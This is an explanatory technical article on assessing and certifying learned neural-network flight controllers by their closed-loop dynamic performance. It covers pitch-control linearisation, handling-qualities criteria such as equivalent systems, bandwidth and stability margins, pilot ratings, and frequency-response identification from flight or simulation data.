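# Certifying learned flight controllers by their dynamic performance

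## The flight-control loop and the opaque controller in it

A flight controller takes commands from a pilot or an autopilot, combines them with readings from the aircraft's sensors, and moves the control surfaces (the elevator for pitch, the ailerons for roll and the rudder for yaw). In a conventional controller, an engineer writes the rule that links readings to movements and chooses every number in it. A learned controller gets its numbers from training, usually as the weights of a neural network, and nobody can check the rule by reading them. An aviation authority still needs evidence that the aircraft is safe. One way to provide it is to assess the dynamic performance of the aircraft with the controller running. This means measuring or proving how the two together respond to commands, recover from disturbances and tolerate change.

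Such an assessment can use the same measures for every kind of controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) compares the tracking, control effort and robustness of a classical controller and four learned ones. It also notes that industry has so far made little use of learned control. Civil aviation has made none, according to *Longitudinal Handling Qualities Evaluation for Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Flight Control* (Jansen and Kampen, 2025), whose stated aim is to translate the "black box" into terms that flight-control engineers already use.

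### One command round the loop

The controller in that study first appeared in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Jansen, 2024). Jansen trained it in simulation to control the pitch rate of a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. The controller is simple enough that one command can be traced around the whole loop.

Suppose the pilot pulls the stick to ask for a pitch rate of one degree per second, nose up. An autopilot would send the same kind of command, computed from an error in altitude or attitude. The command passes through a reference model, a filter that turns the sudden step into the smooth rise of an aircraft that handles well. The system subtracts the measured pitch rate from this target to get an error. One hundred times a second, the controller receives three numbers: the error multiplied by a constant, the pitch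 acceleration, and the current elevator angle. It returns one number between −1 and 1. The system multiplies that number by the elevator's maximum speed, 20 degrees per second, and by the time step, 0.01 seconds, then adds the result to the elevator angle. A single step can therefore move the elevator by at most 0.2 degrees.

The actuator, which drives the elevator, follows the command with a short lag and can deflect the elevator up to 17 degrees one way and 15 the other. The deflected elevator changes the lift on the tail, and the nose begins to rise. This increases the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so the wing's lift grows and the flight path curves upward. Sensors measure the new pitch rate and pitch acceleration and send them back to the controller. Jansen's simulation assumes perfect sensors, whereas real ones add noise and delay.

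The aircraft, actuator, sensors and controller act on one another and together form the closed loop. The pilot feels only the response of this whole loop. A slow actuator can spoil the response of a good controller, and the loop may behave quite differently when the same network controls a different aircraft.

### Stability, linearisation and frequency response

A closed loop is stable if it returns to its steady condition after a disturbance. Feedback usually helps, but it can also destabilize the loop because corrections always arrive a little late. If the aircraft is oscillating and the delay is half a cycle, each correction reinforces the swing it should oppose. If the correction is strong enough, the oscillation grows. Much of the assessment of any flight controller consists of determining how far the loop is from this state.

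The full equations of an aircraft's motion are nonlinear, meaning that twice the cause need not give twice the effect. Engineers therefore choose a steady flight condition, with fixed speed and altitude, and describe only small departures from it, for which effects are close to proportional to causes. This is linearisation. For the Citation at 59.9 metres per second, the coefficients that Jansen lists work out to

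α̇ = −0.74 α + 0.97 q − 0.09 δ

q̇ = −1.47 α − 1.57 q − 6.72 δ

where α is the departure in angle of attack, q the pitch rate, δ the departure in elevator angle, and a dot marks a rate of change. Each coefficient has a physical meaning. The −1.47, for instance, means that one extra degree of angle of attack produces a nose-down pitch acceleration of 1.47 degrees per second squared, which is the aircraft's natural tendency to turn back into the airflow.

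With the elevator held still, these two equations describe the short-period mode, a quick nodding of the nose at nearly constant speed. Here its natural frequency is about 1.6 radians per second and its damping ratio is about 0.72, where 0 means an oscillation that never decays and 1 means a return with no oscillation. A disturbance shrinks to roughly a tenth of its size in two seconds. The aircraft also has a slow pitch mode, the phugoid, in which it trades speed for height and back. Jansen notes that pilots can usually control the phugoid by hand, while the short period largely determines how well the aircraft manoeuvres, so most pitch requirements concern the short period.

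Frequency response is another way to describe the same linear system. An engineer feeds in a smooth, repeating command at one frequency, waits for the response to settle, and records how large the output is compared with the input (the gain) and how far it lags behind (the phase). Repeating this across frequencies completely describes a stable linear system without any knowledge of what is inside. A delay appears as a phase lag that grows with frequency. For example, a delay of a tenth of a second shifts a one-cycle-per-second motion by a tenth of a cycle, or 36 degrees. For pitch control, the range from 0.1 to 10 radians per second matters most because pilots are most sensitive there.

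Both descriptions hold only for small motions near the condition at which they were derived. For example, the elevator can move no faster than 20 degrees per second. This limit has no effect on gentle commands, but when a sharp command requires faster movement, the elevator falls behind and adds a lag to the loop that the linear model doesn't include.

### Gains and weights

The aircraft's coefficients change with speed and altitude, so a conventional controller uses gain scheduling. Engineers choose gains, the multipliers on each measured signal, for a set of flight conditions, and the controller adjusts the gains as the aircraft moves between those conditions.

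At any one flight condition, a linear controller's gains are easy to interpret. For comparison with the network, Jansen wrote one with two gains, one on the pitch-rate error and the other on the pitch acceleration. When the pitch-rate gain is 0.7, an error of one degree per second contributes 0.7 degrees of elevator; at 0.07, it contributes a tenth as much. An inspector can therefore expect close tracking and heavy elevator use with the larger gain, and a sluggish response with the smaller. The simulations matched these expectations. The average tracking error was 1.3 per cent with the larger gain and 7.7 per cent with the smaller, and only the larger gain drove the elevator to its rate limit.

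Readable gains are still a weaker guarantee than they seem. *Control of Flight* (2026), a set of slides on open problems in the field, lists gain scheduling as the baseline architecture in aerospace and says it has "no theoretical justification", though it works well when experts do the design. Gains that suit every design point may still perform poorly between two of them, or when the aircraft passes quickly from one to another. Closed-loop tests therefore have to cover both cases for conventional controllers too.

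In flight, the network that replaces those two gains has three inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units each, and one output. The first layer has 256 adjustable numbers, the second 4,160 and the output 65, for a total of 4,481, none of which is a gain. This total excludes the normalisation layers that rescale signals inside the network. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network is a linear law with three gains, leaving aside normalisation and the final squashing of the output into its range. Each of those gains is a sum over up to 4,096 paths from one input to the output, and each path contributes a product of three weights. When the inputs change enough to switch a unit on or off, all three gains can change at once.

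An assessor can still recover the gains at a chosen operating point by experiment. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) did this for a controller that flew a small drone. It changed one input slightly at a time while holding the others at their level-flight values. The gains were similar to those of the drone's standard hand-tuned autopilot, though the network reacted more strongly to pitch error and added more damping. This result is reassuring about level flight, but it does not show what the gains are in a steep turn.

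Small networks are still used in recent work. *Reinforcement Learning for Null-Space Exploitation in Pseudo-Inverse Control Allocation* (2026) uses a network with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units to help distribute a manoeuvre among several control surfaces. A person still cannot interpret a network of this size, although a computer can evaluate it in an instant.

### What networks do in flight control

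*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) gives the usual reasons for accepting this trade: the dynamics may be too complex for traditional design, or data may be easier to collect than a model is to build. The network need not be the whole controller. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) surveys about three decades of work and describes several roles for the network.

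In the most cautious arrangement, a conventional controller stabilises the aircraft as its designers modelled it, and a network adds a correction for errors in the model. A network can also learn the model itself. If the aircraft obeys ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is its state and u the control input, the network estimates the unknown functions f and g, and a separate control law uses the estimates. In direct control, the network produces u itself. Jansen's controller works this way, as do most recent controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator and receives higher numerical rewards for better ones.

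NASA and Boeing flew neural networks on a crewed aircraft, a modified F-15B fighter, in a ten-year programme that began in 1999. The first networks estimated the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients, and by 2006 the programme had moved to a network that corrected the control commands in flight. Emami and colleagues report better pitch performance with simulated structural damage but mixed results with control-surface faults, including occasional roll oscillations that the pilot's corrections sustained.

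### Frozen and adaptive controllers

The most important distinction for an assessor is whether a controller is frozen, keeping the parameters it had at installation, or adaptive, changing them during flight. The F-15B programme used both kinds. In *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, a NASA report written for that programme, Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) considered the frozen kind easier to verify because an engineer can compute the expected output in advance, within a known error. A test of an adaptive controller applies only to the parameters it had at the time. Researchers are still developing adaptive controllers. In *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft*, Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez (2026) control the pitch rate of a Cessna Citation X with a network whose weights adjust online to compensate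 for errors in the aircraft model.

A controller with frozen weights can still have memory. A recurrent network stores an internal state between steps, so the same readings can produce different outputs depending on what happened earlier. In a feedforward network, signals run one way from input to output, so the output depends only on the present inputs. Memory can also be stored outside the network. Jansen's network is feedforward, but the system around it adds each small movement to the last elevator angle, so the stored angle depends on earlier movements.

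### Three degrees of opacity

"Opaque" covers several situations that differ in the evidence an assessor can gather. The supplier may hand over the weights, which the assessor can use in computations but cannot read as a design. It may instead withhold the weights and provide a sealed unit that returns outputs for the assessor's inputs. Or the assessor may have only the finished aircraft and permission to fly it.

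| Access | Evidence it permits | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weights available but unreadable | Exact local gains at any condition; mathematical proofs about the output and, with an aircraft model, about the closed loop; everything in the rows below | A design rationale for each number |
| Controller can only be queried | Outputs for chosen inputs; estimated local gains; simulation with the controller connected to an aircraft model; everything in the row below | Proof about inputs nobody tried, unless an assumption about the controller fills the gaps |
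| Only the whole aircraft can be flown | Records of commands and responses; closed-loop frequency response and handling qualities; stability margins, if the assessor can inject test signals or delays into the loop | The controller's own share in the response; conditions too dangerous to fly |

The largest loss is access to the network's weights. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a network satisfies a stated property, needs the network's internal structure, which suppliers of proprietary models don't disclose. It adds that the computation becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, but this matters less here because Jansen's network has 128 hidden units. For a flight controller of this size, getting the supplier's consent may be harder than doing the computation.

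### Verification, validation and certification

Verification asks whether the product meets its written requirements, and validation asks whether it does the job its users need. Under the checks that Mackall and colleagues list for neural networks, verification requires much more access to the network and its development than validation does. For verification, they want engineers to check the learning algorithm, the training data, the rule for stopping training and the layout of the network, and to confirm that loading the weights into the aircraft did not alter them. An outside assessor can do hardly any of this. For validation, they ask for frequency response, gain and phase margins, behaviour under failures, worst-case timing and an evaluation by pilots, nearly all of which an assessor can obtain without reading the weights.

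Certification is the legal act by which the authority finds that an aircraft, with everything installed in it, complies with the airworthiness rules. The authority relies on the applicant's verification and validation as evidence. Regulators are still developing the rules for learned systems. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, in response to the Union's AI Act.

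## Choosing performance criteria that do not depend on the controller's design

An assessor who needs requirements that apply to any controller can start from the standards that armed forces wrote for piloted aircraft. *MIL-F-8785C, Military Specification* (1980) covers the flying qualities of US military aeroplanes and applies "regardless of design implementation or flight control system mechanization", which includes neural networks as well as mechanical controls. The assessor still has to choose among its limits and those of later standards, because each limit is based on assumptions about how the aircraft responds and who is flying it.

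### From modes to responses

Early requirements described the airframe. According to the USAF Test Pilot School's *Flying Qualities Phase* (1988), when aircraft were simple, they all had the same five modes of motion. Two are the short period and the phugoid. The other three involve roll and yaw: the roll mode (how quickly a roll builds up and dies away), the spiral (a slow drift into or out of a turn) and the Dutch roll (the nose wags as the wings rock). A specification could limit each mode's frequency, damping or time constant, and an engineer could check it by disturbing the aircraft and recording the motion.

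The first electronic aids left this scheme intact. *Develop a Method of Compliance to Support Certification of Advanced Flight Controls* (Lotterio, 2022), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the example of a pitch damper, which feeds the measured pitch rate back to the elevator. The damper changes the damping of the short period but does not remove this mode. Fly-by-wire systems, in which electrical signals replace the mechanical link between pilot and control surfaces, can change the modes much more. A controller that lets the pilot directly command the flight path suppresses some natural modes and introduces new ones. Filters, actuators and digital computation add further dynamics, mostly at high frequencies, where they delay the response without noticeably changing its size. An engineer looking for the short period of such an aircraft may find several candidates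 or none.

The standards therefore described what the pilot experiences at the stick, regardless of what produces it. Setting limits on that experience required a measure of the pilot's opinion.

### Pilot ratings and the three Levels

The usual measure is the Cooper-Harper scale. A test pilot flies a defined task and then judges, in turn, whether the aircraft is controllable, whether the pilot can reach adequate performance with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. These judgments lead to a rating between 1 (excellent) and 10 (control lost during part of the task).

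The rating measures compensation, the effort a pilot makes beyond what the same task would take in an excellent aircraft. A good aircraft should not get a poor rating because a hard task tires the pilot, even if an easy task in a bad aircraft would be just as tiring. Lotterio would restrict the scale to test pilots because the pilot must know how much work the task itself requires.

The military standards group the results into Levels, which Lotterio ties to two envelopes. The operational envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, load factors and attitudes in which the aircraft must do its job. The limit envelope extends to what the aircraft can physically withstand.

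| Level | Cooper-Harper rating | Meaning | Where Lotterio would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | Satisfactory without improvement | Required throughout the operational envelope in normal operation |
| 2 | 4 to 6 | The pilot can do the task, with more work or less precision | After certain failures, in adverse weather, or between the operational and limit envelopes |
| 3 | 7 to 9 | Controllable, but with excessive workload or inadequate performance | Only in exceptional cases, such as recovery from loss of control after a failure |

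Researchers set the numerical limits by having pilots rate many aircraft configurations and comparing the ratings with measured properties of the response. A Level 1 limit is therefore a prediction that pilots would rate the aircraft between 1 and 3, and it is only as reliable as the data behind it. Field, Rossitto and Mitchell, in *Landing Approach Flying Qualities Criteria For Active Control Transport Aircraft*, note that such data had been available for fighters for decades but were scarce for electronically controlled transports, which led Boeing to run in-flight simulations in the 1990s. Limits can also depend on where the pilot sits, and Bailey (1986), in *Experimental Investigation of the Short-Period Requirements of MIL-F-8785C*, concluded that the minimum short-period frequency could be relaxed when the pilot is ahead of the point about which the aircraft rotates. Moorhouse and Woodcock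 (1982) published the supporting data for the changes that produced MIL-F-8785C, so an assessor can check where many of the limits came from.

### Equivalent systems

The low-order equivalent system kept the old limits usable. An engineer takes the measured response of the complete aircraft, however complicated, and finds the simple aircraft that would respond most like it. For pitch, the simple aircraft has the transfer function

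q / F = K e^(−τs) (s + 1/T) / (s² + 2ζωs + ω²)

A transfer function gives the gain and phase at every frequency. In this one, q is the pitch rate, F is the stick force and s is the frequency variable. The denominator describes an ordinary short-period mode with natural frequency ω and damping ratio ζ. T is the lag between a change in pitch attitude and the resulting change in flight path. The factor e^(−τs) is a pure delay of τ seconds that represents the combined lag of all the filters, actuators and computation.

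The fitted ω and ζ must then meet the same limits as those of a simple aircraft. One of these limits uses the control anticipation parameter (CAP), the initial pitch acceleration divided by the steady change in load factor after a step command. The delay needed its own limit because simple aircraft had hardly any delay. MIL-F-8785C allows up to 0.10 seconds for Level 1, 0.20 for Level 2 and 0.25 for Level 3.

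None of these numbers is useful if the fit is poor. MIL-STD-1797B, a later version of the military standard, therefore includes bands for the acceptable mismatch at each frequency, which are narrowest where pilots work hardest. Researchers derived the bands from in-flight simulation. A mismatch inside them changes the pilot's rating by no more than one point. If the mismatch falls outside them, the standard recommends a criterion that applies directly to the actual response.

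### Bandwidth and phase delay

The bandwidth criterion does not depend on the controller's design. It measures how fast a pilot can track a pitch target, by moving the stick in proportion to the error, before the aircraft starts to oscillate. All the data come from the frequency response of pitch attitude to stick force.

The engineer first finds the frequency ω₁₈₀ at which the attitude lags the stick by 180 degrees, the half-cycle lag at which corrections feed an oscillation. The phase bandwidth is the frequency at which the lag is only 135 degrees, which leaves 45 in hand. The gain bandwidth is the frequency at which the attitude responds with twice the amplitude it has at ω₁₈₀, so that the pilot could double the strength of the corrections (6 decibels) before reaching the edge of stability. The lower of the two is the bandwidth. The phase delay describes what happens beyond it:

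τₚ = Δφ / (2ω₁₈₀)

where Δφ is the extra lag, in radians, that builds up between ω₁₈₀ and twice that frequency. A large value means that control deteriorates abruptly as the pilot works faster.

Suppose that an aircraft's pitch rate follows the stick with a time constant of 0.3 seconds and a delay of 0.1 seconds. The attitude lags the stick by 135 degrees at 2.1 radians per second and by 180 degrees at 5.5, while the gain bandwidth is 3.6. The bandwidth is therefore 2.1 radians per second, and the phase delay is 0.07 seconds. If a slower computer raises the delay to 0.2 seconds, the bandwidth falls to 1.6 and the phase delay doubles to 0.14. On Lotterio's chart for approach and landing, this is about where the phase delay begins to outweigh the bandwidth in deciding the Level.

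Lotterio recommends that the FAA adopt this criterion as its reference and calls it necessary and sufficient for predicting handling qualities. "Sufficient" is too strong, because the same study lists two gaps. The criterion has no upper limit on bandwidth, so an aircraft that responds too abruptly can pass. It also gives a misleadingly low bandwidth when the amplitude changes little with frequency. Its main advantage is that it applies to helicopters as well as aeroplanes and requires neither modes nor a fitted model.

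Another criterion, Neal-Smith, models the pilot as a gain, a fixed delay of 0.3 seconds and an adjustable filter. The analyst tunes the gain and filter for a tracking task, then checks how much filtering the pilot has to supply and how strongly the loop formed by the pilot and aircraft resonates. The result therefore depends on the tracking speed the analyst assumes.

### Limits on the step response

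An assessor can also command a step and measure the rise time, the overshoot and the final value. Some older criteria limit dropback, the amount by which the nose falls back when the pilot releases the stick. Such limits need no linear model, so they suit a network whose effective gains change with the size of its inputs. But the results hold only for the steps commanded, so a controller that passes at one degree per second may still fail at five.

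### Required stability margins

The best-known margin requirement, 6 decibels of gain and 45 degrees of phase, comes from standards for the control system. Lotterio quotes the values from the industry standard SAE AS94900 and gives MIL-DTL-9490E as their military counterpart. They vary with airspeed and with the frequency of the motion:

| Frequency of the mode | Within operational speeds | At the limit airspeed |
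|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 Hz | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | ±3 dB, ±20° |
| From 0.06 Hz to the first structural vibration | ±6 dB, ±45° | ±4.5 dB, ±30° |
| Above the first structural vibration | ±8 dB, ±60° | ±6 dB, ±45° |

Below the minimum operational speed, the requirement is 6 decibels with no phase limit. At 1.15 times the limit airspeed, the aircraft only has to be stable at its nominal gain and phase. The short-period mode of Jansen's Citation, at about 0.25 Hz, falls in the middle row.

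The ±6 dB requirement means that the loop must remain stable if its gain doubles or halves. The lower limit matters for an airframe that is unstable by itself, because too little feedback lets it diverge. The values apply at the worst permitted mass and centre of gravity. An engineer checks them at the input to each actuator in turn, with all the other loops closed.

The bandwidth criterion also uses margins of 6 decibels and 45 degrees, but it applies them to the loop the pilot closes, to define how fast the pilot can work while keeping those margins. The margin requirement applies them to the controller's own feedback loop, without pilot input. An aircraft can therefore meet the margin requirement comfortably and still respond too slowly for its pilot.

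### Flown tasks

*Handling Qualities Requirements for Military Rotorcraft* (2000), the US Army standard known as ADS-33E-PRF, adds mission task elements. These are short, standard manoeuvres, such as holding a hover or stopping quickly at a marked point, with stated tolerances for desired and adequate performance. The pilot bases a Cooper-Harper rating on these tolerances. Under the standard, the chosen tasks must represent the whole range of intended use. They also determine how much agility the aircraft needs, which in turn determines the numerical limits that apply to it.

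This method does not assume linearity, since the pilot flies the real aircraft through the real task. An FAA report describes the approach, in which at least three test pilots fly each manoeuvre to assign a Level. It also notes that MIL-DTL-32742(AR) has replaced the Army standard. Lotterio, writing for the National Test Pilot School in California, reports that the school's pilots gave consistent ratings even when their flying experience differed widely. Simulators worked less well, partly because they lacked the fine ground texture and wide view that pilots use. None of the school's aircraft, including the certified ones, could fly every task that applied to it, so an assessor has to adapt the tasks to the vehicle.

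A few pilots can test only a few conditions, and they adapt to the aircraft. A good pilot may stay within the tolerances even when the aircraft is close to handling badly, and only the pilot's rating or comments will show the problem.

### What each criterion presupposes

| Criterion | Quantity measured | Limit | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent system | Frequency, damping and delay of the fitted model | Delay of 0.10, 0.20 or 0.25 s for Levels 1, 2 and 3; frequency and damping by type of aircraft and flight phase | A nearly linear response that is constant in time; a model suited to the type of response; a human pilot |
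| CAP | Initial pitch acceleration divided by steady change in load factor | Boundaries for each flight phase, with a separate limit on damping | Flight on the wings; a step command that produces a steady load factor; a pilot who feels the acceleration |
| Bandwidth and phase delay | Frequency response from stick to attitude | Boundaries on a chart for each flight phase | Linearity; constancy in time; an amplitude that falls clearly with frequency; a pilot who tracks attitude |
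| Step-response limits | Rise time, overshoot, dropback, final value | Set in the aircraft's own specification | A known type of response; a stated input size |
| Stability margins | Change in gain or phase that makes the loop unstable | ±6 dB and ±45° for most rigid-body motion | Linearity near each flight condition; constancy in time; no pilot |
| Mission task elements | Errors in the task and the pilot's rating | Desired and adequate tolerances; a Level | Tasks that represent the aircraft's use; a pilot, or an automatic system in the pilot's place |

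Linearity and constancy are the assumptions that most need checking with a learned controller. An engineer who designs a linear control law knows where it stops being linear, usually at a deliberately placed limiter. In a neural network, training determines where the set of active units changes, and the controller's response changes with it. Repeating each measurement with several input sizes will expose many of these changes. An adaptive controller violates constancy by definition, and a controller with fixed weights can violate it if it has memory.

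Past success with the criteria carries over only partly to learned controllers. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) judged that meeting MIL-F-8785C arguably makes one kind of pilot-induced oscillation negligible, the kind in which aircraft and pilot behave almost linearly. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's own corrections sustain the swing. The judgement applies to fixed-wing aircraft with modest augmentation and conventional powered actuators, so it does not cover a network with full authority over the elevator.

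### Why the type of response matters

In a rate-command system, holding the stick to one side of centre makes the nose keep rotating at a steady rate. In an attitude-command system, the same input moves the nose to a new angle, where it stops. Both can be good designs. Lotterio uses a first-order lag with a delay as the equivalent system for rate command, and a second-order lag with a delay for attitude command.

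An assessor who assumes the wrong response type can get a convincing but wrong answer. Suppose an attitude-command system has a natural frequency of 3 radians per second, a damping ratio of 0.7 and, for simplicity, no delay. The assessor assumes rate command and fits a first-order lag to data from quick stick movements, which contain mostly high frequencies. The best match has a time constant of 1/(2 × 0.7 × 3), or 0.24 seconds. At 9 radians per second, this model matches the true pitch-rate response to within 10 per cent in amplitude and 3 degrees in phase, so the assessor would report a rate-command aircraft that responds briskly. At 0.3 radians per second, however, the model predicts seven times the actual pitch rate, and a pilot who holds the stick back to keep the nose rising will find that it stops. Data that include low frequencies reveal the mistake.

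CAP fails in another way, because its denominator can be zero. Once an attitude-command system has settled at its new angle, the flight path catches up with the nose and the angle of attack returns to its starting value. At constant speed, the change in load factor, which is CAP's denominator, then returns to zero. Lotterio rules out CAP for rate-command systems as well, but Jansen calculated it for a controller that tracks pitch rate. The calculation is defensible if the reference model ahead of the network gives the aircraft a conventional short-period response. The resulting Level depends on that condition, so an assessor should record the condition.

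Even an assessment based only on behaviour requires knowing the controller's response type. The assessor can identify it without inspecting the controller's design, by holding a step command long enough to see which quantity settles at a steady value. It is better, though, to ask the supplier which response type is intended in each flight phase and when it changes, because a few step commands in cruise would not reveal a switch from rate command to attitude command just before landing.

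### Aircraft without a pilot

Stability margins remain fully meaningful for uncrewed aircraft because they never involved a pilot. Cooper-Harper ratings and the control anticipation parameter (CAP) lose their meaning for these aircraft, because the ratings are pilots' own assessments and CAP came from studying how pilots judge an aircraft's response.

Pilot-based criteria for delay and bandwidth apply only partly to autopilots. Delay harms an autopilot that steers through the inner pitch loop just as it harms a pilot, but the 0.10-second limit rests on pilots' opinions. The autopilot's designer can instead derive a limit from the outer loop. If that loop has a crossover frequency of 1 radian per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds reduces its phase margin by 6 degrees, which is probably acceptable. At 4 radians per second, the same delay reduces it by 23 degrees, about half of a 45-degree margin.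 The pilots' limit could therefore be too strict for one autopilot and too loose for another.

Test tasks flown by pilots are the easiest to adapt, because software can be held to the same tolerances on position, height or attitude. An FAA report calls such tests Automation Qualities Task Elements and demonstrates them on automatic transitions between hover and forward flight. With no pilot to rate the workload, the score consists only of the errors, so the test team should also record control activity and how close the actuators came to their limits.

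Many aircraft without a pilot on board still have a remote pilot. The FAA (2026) published recommended rules for a remotely piloted powered-lift vehicle with two levels of automation. Lotterio assumes that air taxis capable of autonomous flight will revert to full manual control when the automation fails. The pilot criteria then apply to the manual mode, and a remote pilot's delay has to include the delay of the radio link.

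### Civil rules and the FAA-sponsored proposals

Civil requirements are mostly qualitative, whereas military ones use numbers wherever possible and specify flight tests with several pilots and a rating scale, according to a report from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). When fly-by-wire airliners did not fit the existing civil rules, the FAA wrote special conditions for each type. One requires flight tests to show that a sidestick causes no "unsuitable pilot-in-the-loop control characteristics" in precise tasks and turbulence. Another requires stable gain and phase margins but gives no values for them. This wording leaves designers free to try something new, but an applicant can't know in advance what will count as unsuitable.

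Lotterio proposes that the applicant define the envelopes and the required Levels before the first flight. The FAA would require a design to meet the numerical criteria before flight test, and pilots would then fly handling-qualities tasks to confirm the predictions. A follow-up study, *Aviation Safety Research on Developing Mission Task Elements* (Lotterio, Pingitore and Di Francesco, 2023), describes the manoeuvres that supply the data, including frequency sweeps and doublets (a push followed immediately by an equal pull). Both studies are research for the FAA and carry a notice that they are not FAA policy.

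The FAA's guidance for airliners supports using both numerical requirements and pilot ratings, because it records that meeting the numerical requirements alone did not guarantee good flying qualities. However, in an FAA report on simulated electric air taxis, the researchers did not conclude that Cooper-Harper ratings helped certification. EASA has gone further towards using ratings, and its proposed means of compliance for air taxis include a minimum handling-qualities rating, according to CompositesWorld's *EASA releases proposed methods for VTOL certification* (2020). The case for numerical requirements is stronger than usual when the controller is opaque, because no one can inspect the design to make up for limited flight testing.

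### Turning a vague requirement into a testable one

Take the requirement that an aircraft "must respond promptly to pitch commands on approach". Two competent test teams could disagree about whether it does. A testable version for a rate-command aircraft might read as follows, where all the values except the 0.10 seconds are illustrative:

> The response to a step command shall have an equivalent time delay of at most 0.10 seconds, and the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the delay shall lie below this limit. These requirements apply to step commands of 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees per second, nose up and nose down, with all systems working, at 60 to 80 metres per second and below 1,000 metres, at every permitted mass and centre of gravity, and in no more than light turbulence.

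The opening conditions define the envelope in which the aircraft must meet the criterion. Without them, an applicant could test on a calm day with the centre of gravity in the most favourable place. The envelope should specify ranges for both mass and the moments of inertia, which determine how readily the aircraft rotates. Lotterio wants a tolerance for the moments of inertia calculated at 95.5 per cent confidence, noting that the present standard for light aircraft gives none.

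The size of the input matters. A large enough step will drive the elevator to its speed limit and add delay whatever the controller does, while a very small one may disappear in sensor noise. Input sizes should match what pilots or autopilots command in normal use. A separate requirement, with a looser limit, can cover the largest command the system accepts.

The aircraft passes only if the whole confidence interval is within the limit. If the best estimate is 0.09 seconds with an uncertainty of 0.02 either way, the aircraft has not passed, and the test team needs more data. The requirement should also name the equivalent system and specify that the fit must stay inside the mismatch bands, or an applicant could pass with a model that doesn't describe the aircraft. For a controller with memory, the limit must also hold when the step follows a turn, a climb or a series of large commands.

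## Measuring handling qualities from commands and responses

To check a requirement like the one above, a test team records the pilot's or autopilot's commands and the resulting motion, from which it can estimate delay, frequency, damping and CAP. Engineers have long done this with real aircraft. In *Identification and Verification of Frequency-Domain Models for XV-15 Tilt-Rotor Aircraft Dynamics*, Tischler, Leung and Dugan (1984) fitted transfer functions to frequency responses from flight tests at 170 knots and derived handling-quality parameters from them. In *Low Order Equivalent System Identification for the Tu-144LL Supersonic Transport Aircraft*, Morelli (2000) fitted equivalent systems to flight data from a much larger aircraft. Jansen applied much of the same procedure to a reinforcement-learned controller, but only in simulation.

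### Trim and test input

The team first trims the aircraft by setting the elevator and thrust so that it flies steadily with no command, and records the speed, altitude, mass and centre of gravity. If the controller has memory, the team also waits for the stored values to settle, since otherwise two identical tests could start from different conditions.

The equivalent system and CAP both assume constant speed, so testers need to monitor speed throughout the test. In one of Jansen's simulations at 140 metres per second, the thrust reached its limit after about nine seconds and the aircraft slowed for the rest of the 30-second run.

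The engineer next chooses the command. A frequency sweep is a smooth oscillation that gradually speeds up. It covers the whole range that matters to pilots, from 0.1 to 10 radians per second, but one cycle at 0.1 radians per second lasts 63 seconds, so a full sweep takes minutes. The 3-2-1-1 signal is quicker, with four steps in alternating directions that last three, two, one and one units of time. If the unit is one second, the steps resemble half-cycles at about 1.0, 1.6 and 3.1 radians per second, so most of the information is near the short-period frequency and little is at either end of the range. A sweep is better for estimating a frequency response, while the 3-2-1-1 signal works well for checking a model against motion that the engineer did not use to fit it.

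The recording should include the command, pitch rate, load factor, airspeed, and elevator position and speed. The fit does not use the elevator data, but without them the team could miss that the elevator had reached a limit.

### From the recording to a frequency response

A computer divides the recording into overlapping segments and calculates how much of each frequency the command and the pitch rate contain. It averages the results over the segments and estimates the frequency response as

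H(ω) = Sxy / Sxx

where x is the command, y is the pitch rate, and ω is the frequency at which the engineer evaluates them. Sxx is the power of the command at that frequency. Sxy, the cross-spectrum, measures what the two signals have in common, including the phase between them. The size of H is the gain and its angle is the phase.

The engineer then checks the coherence:

γ² = |Sxy|² / (Sxx Syy)

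Coherence is 1 when a linear response to the command accounts for all the pitch rate at a given frequency, and 0 when it accounts for none. Engineers often discard data with coherence below about 0.6. Turbulence, sensor noise and nonlinear behaviour reduce coherence, so a low value in calm air suggests that the loop is not responding linearly.

High coherence doesn't prove that the controller is linear. In a simulation without noise, if every segment contains the same command, a nonlinear controller distorts each response in the same way and the coherence stays at 1. Changing the size of the command is a better test of linearity. The pilot should also avoid correcting for gusts during a sweep, because the command would then depend on the response, which would bias the estimate.

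An assessor who has a simulator and can query the controller can skip recording commands and responses. The assessor can instead change each input and state slightly around trim to get a linear model of the aircraft and controller, then calculate the frequency response from that model. Jansen used this method, which is fast enough to repeat after every round of training.

### Fitting the equivalent system

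The equivalent system has the form given earlier, with the pitch-rate command in place of the stick force:

q / q_cmd = K (s + 1/T) e^(−τs) / (s² + 2ζωs + ω²)

where ω now stands for the natural frequency of the short period. Jansen's printed equation omits the s from the middle term of the denominator. Anyone who copies it will model an aircraft whose pitch oscillations never die away.

A search routine adjusts K, T, τ, ζ and ω to minimise the cost

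J = (20/N) Σ [ κ₁ (ΔG)² + κ₂ (Δφ)² ]

The sum covers N frequencies, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. ΔG and Δφ are the differences in gain (in decibels) and phase (in degrees) between the aircraft and the fitted model. The factor 20/N makes the results comparable with those from older studies that used 20 frequencies. Those studies usually set κ₁ to 1 and κ₂ to 0.02, so that a phase error of 7 degrees counts about as much as a gain error of 1 decibel. Jansen varied both weights with frequency, based on how much mismatch a pilot would notice. These bounds are tightest between about 1 and 4 radians per second.

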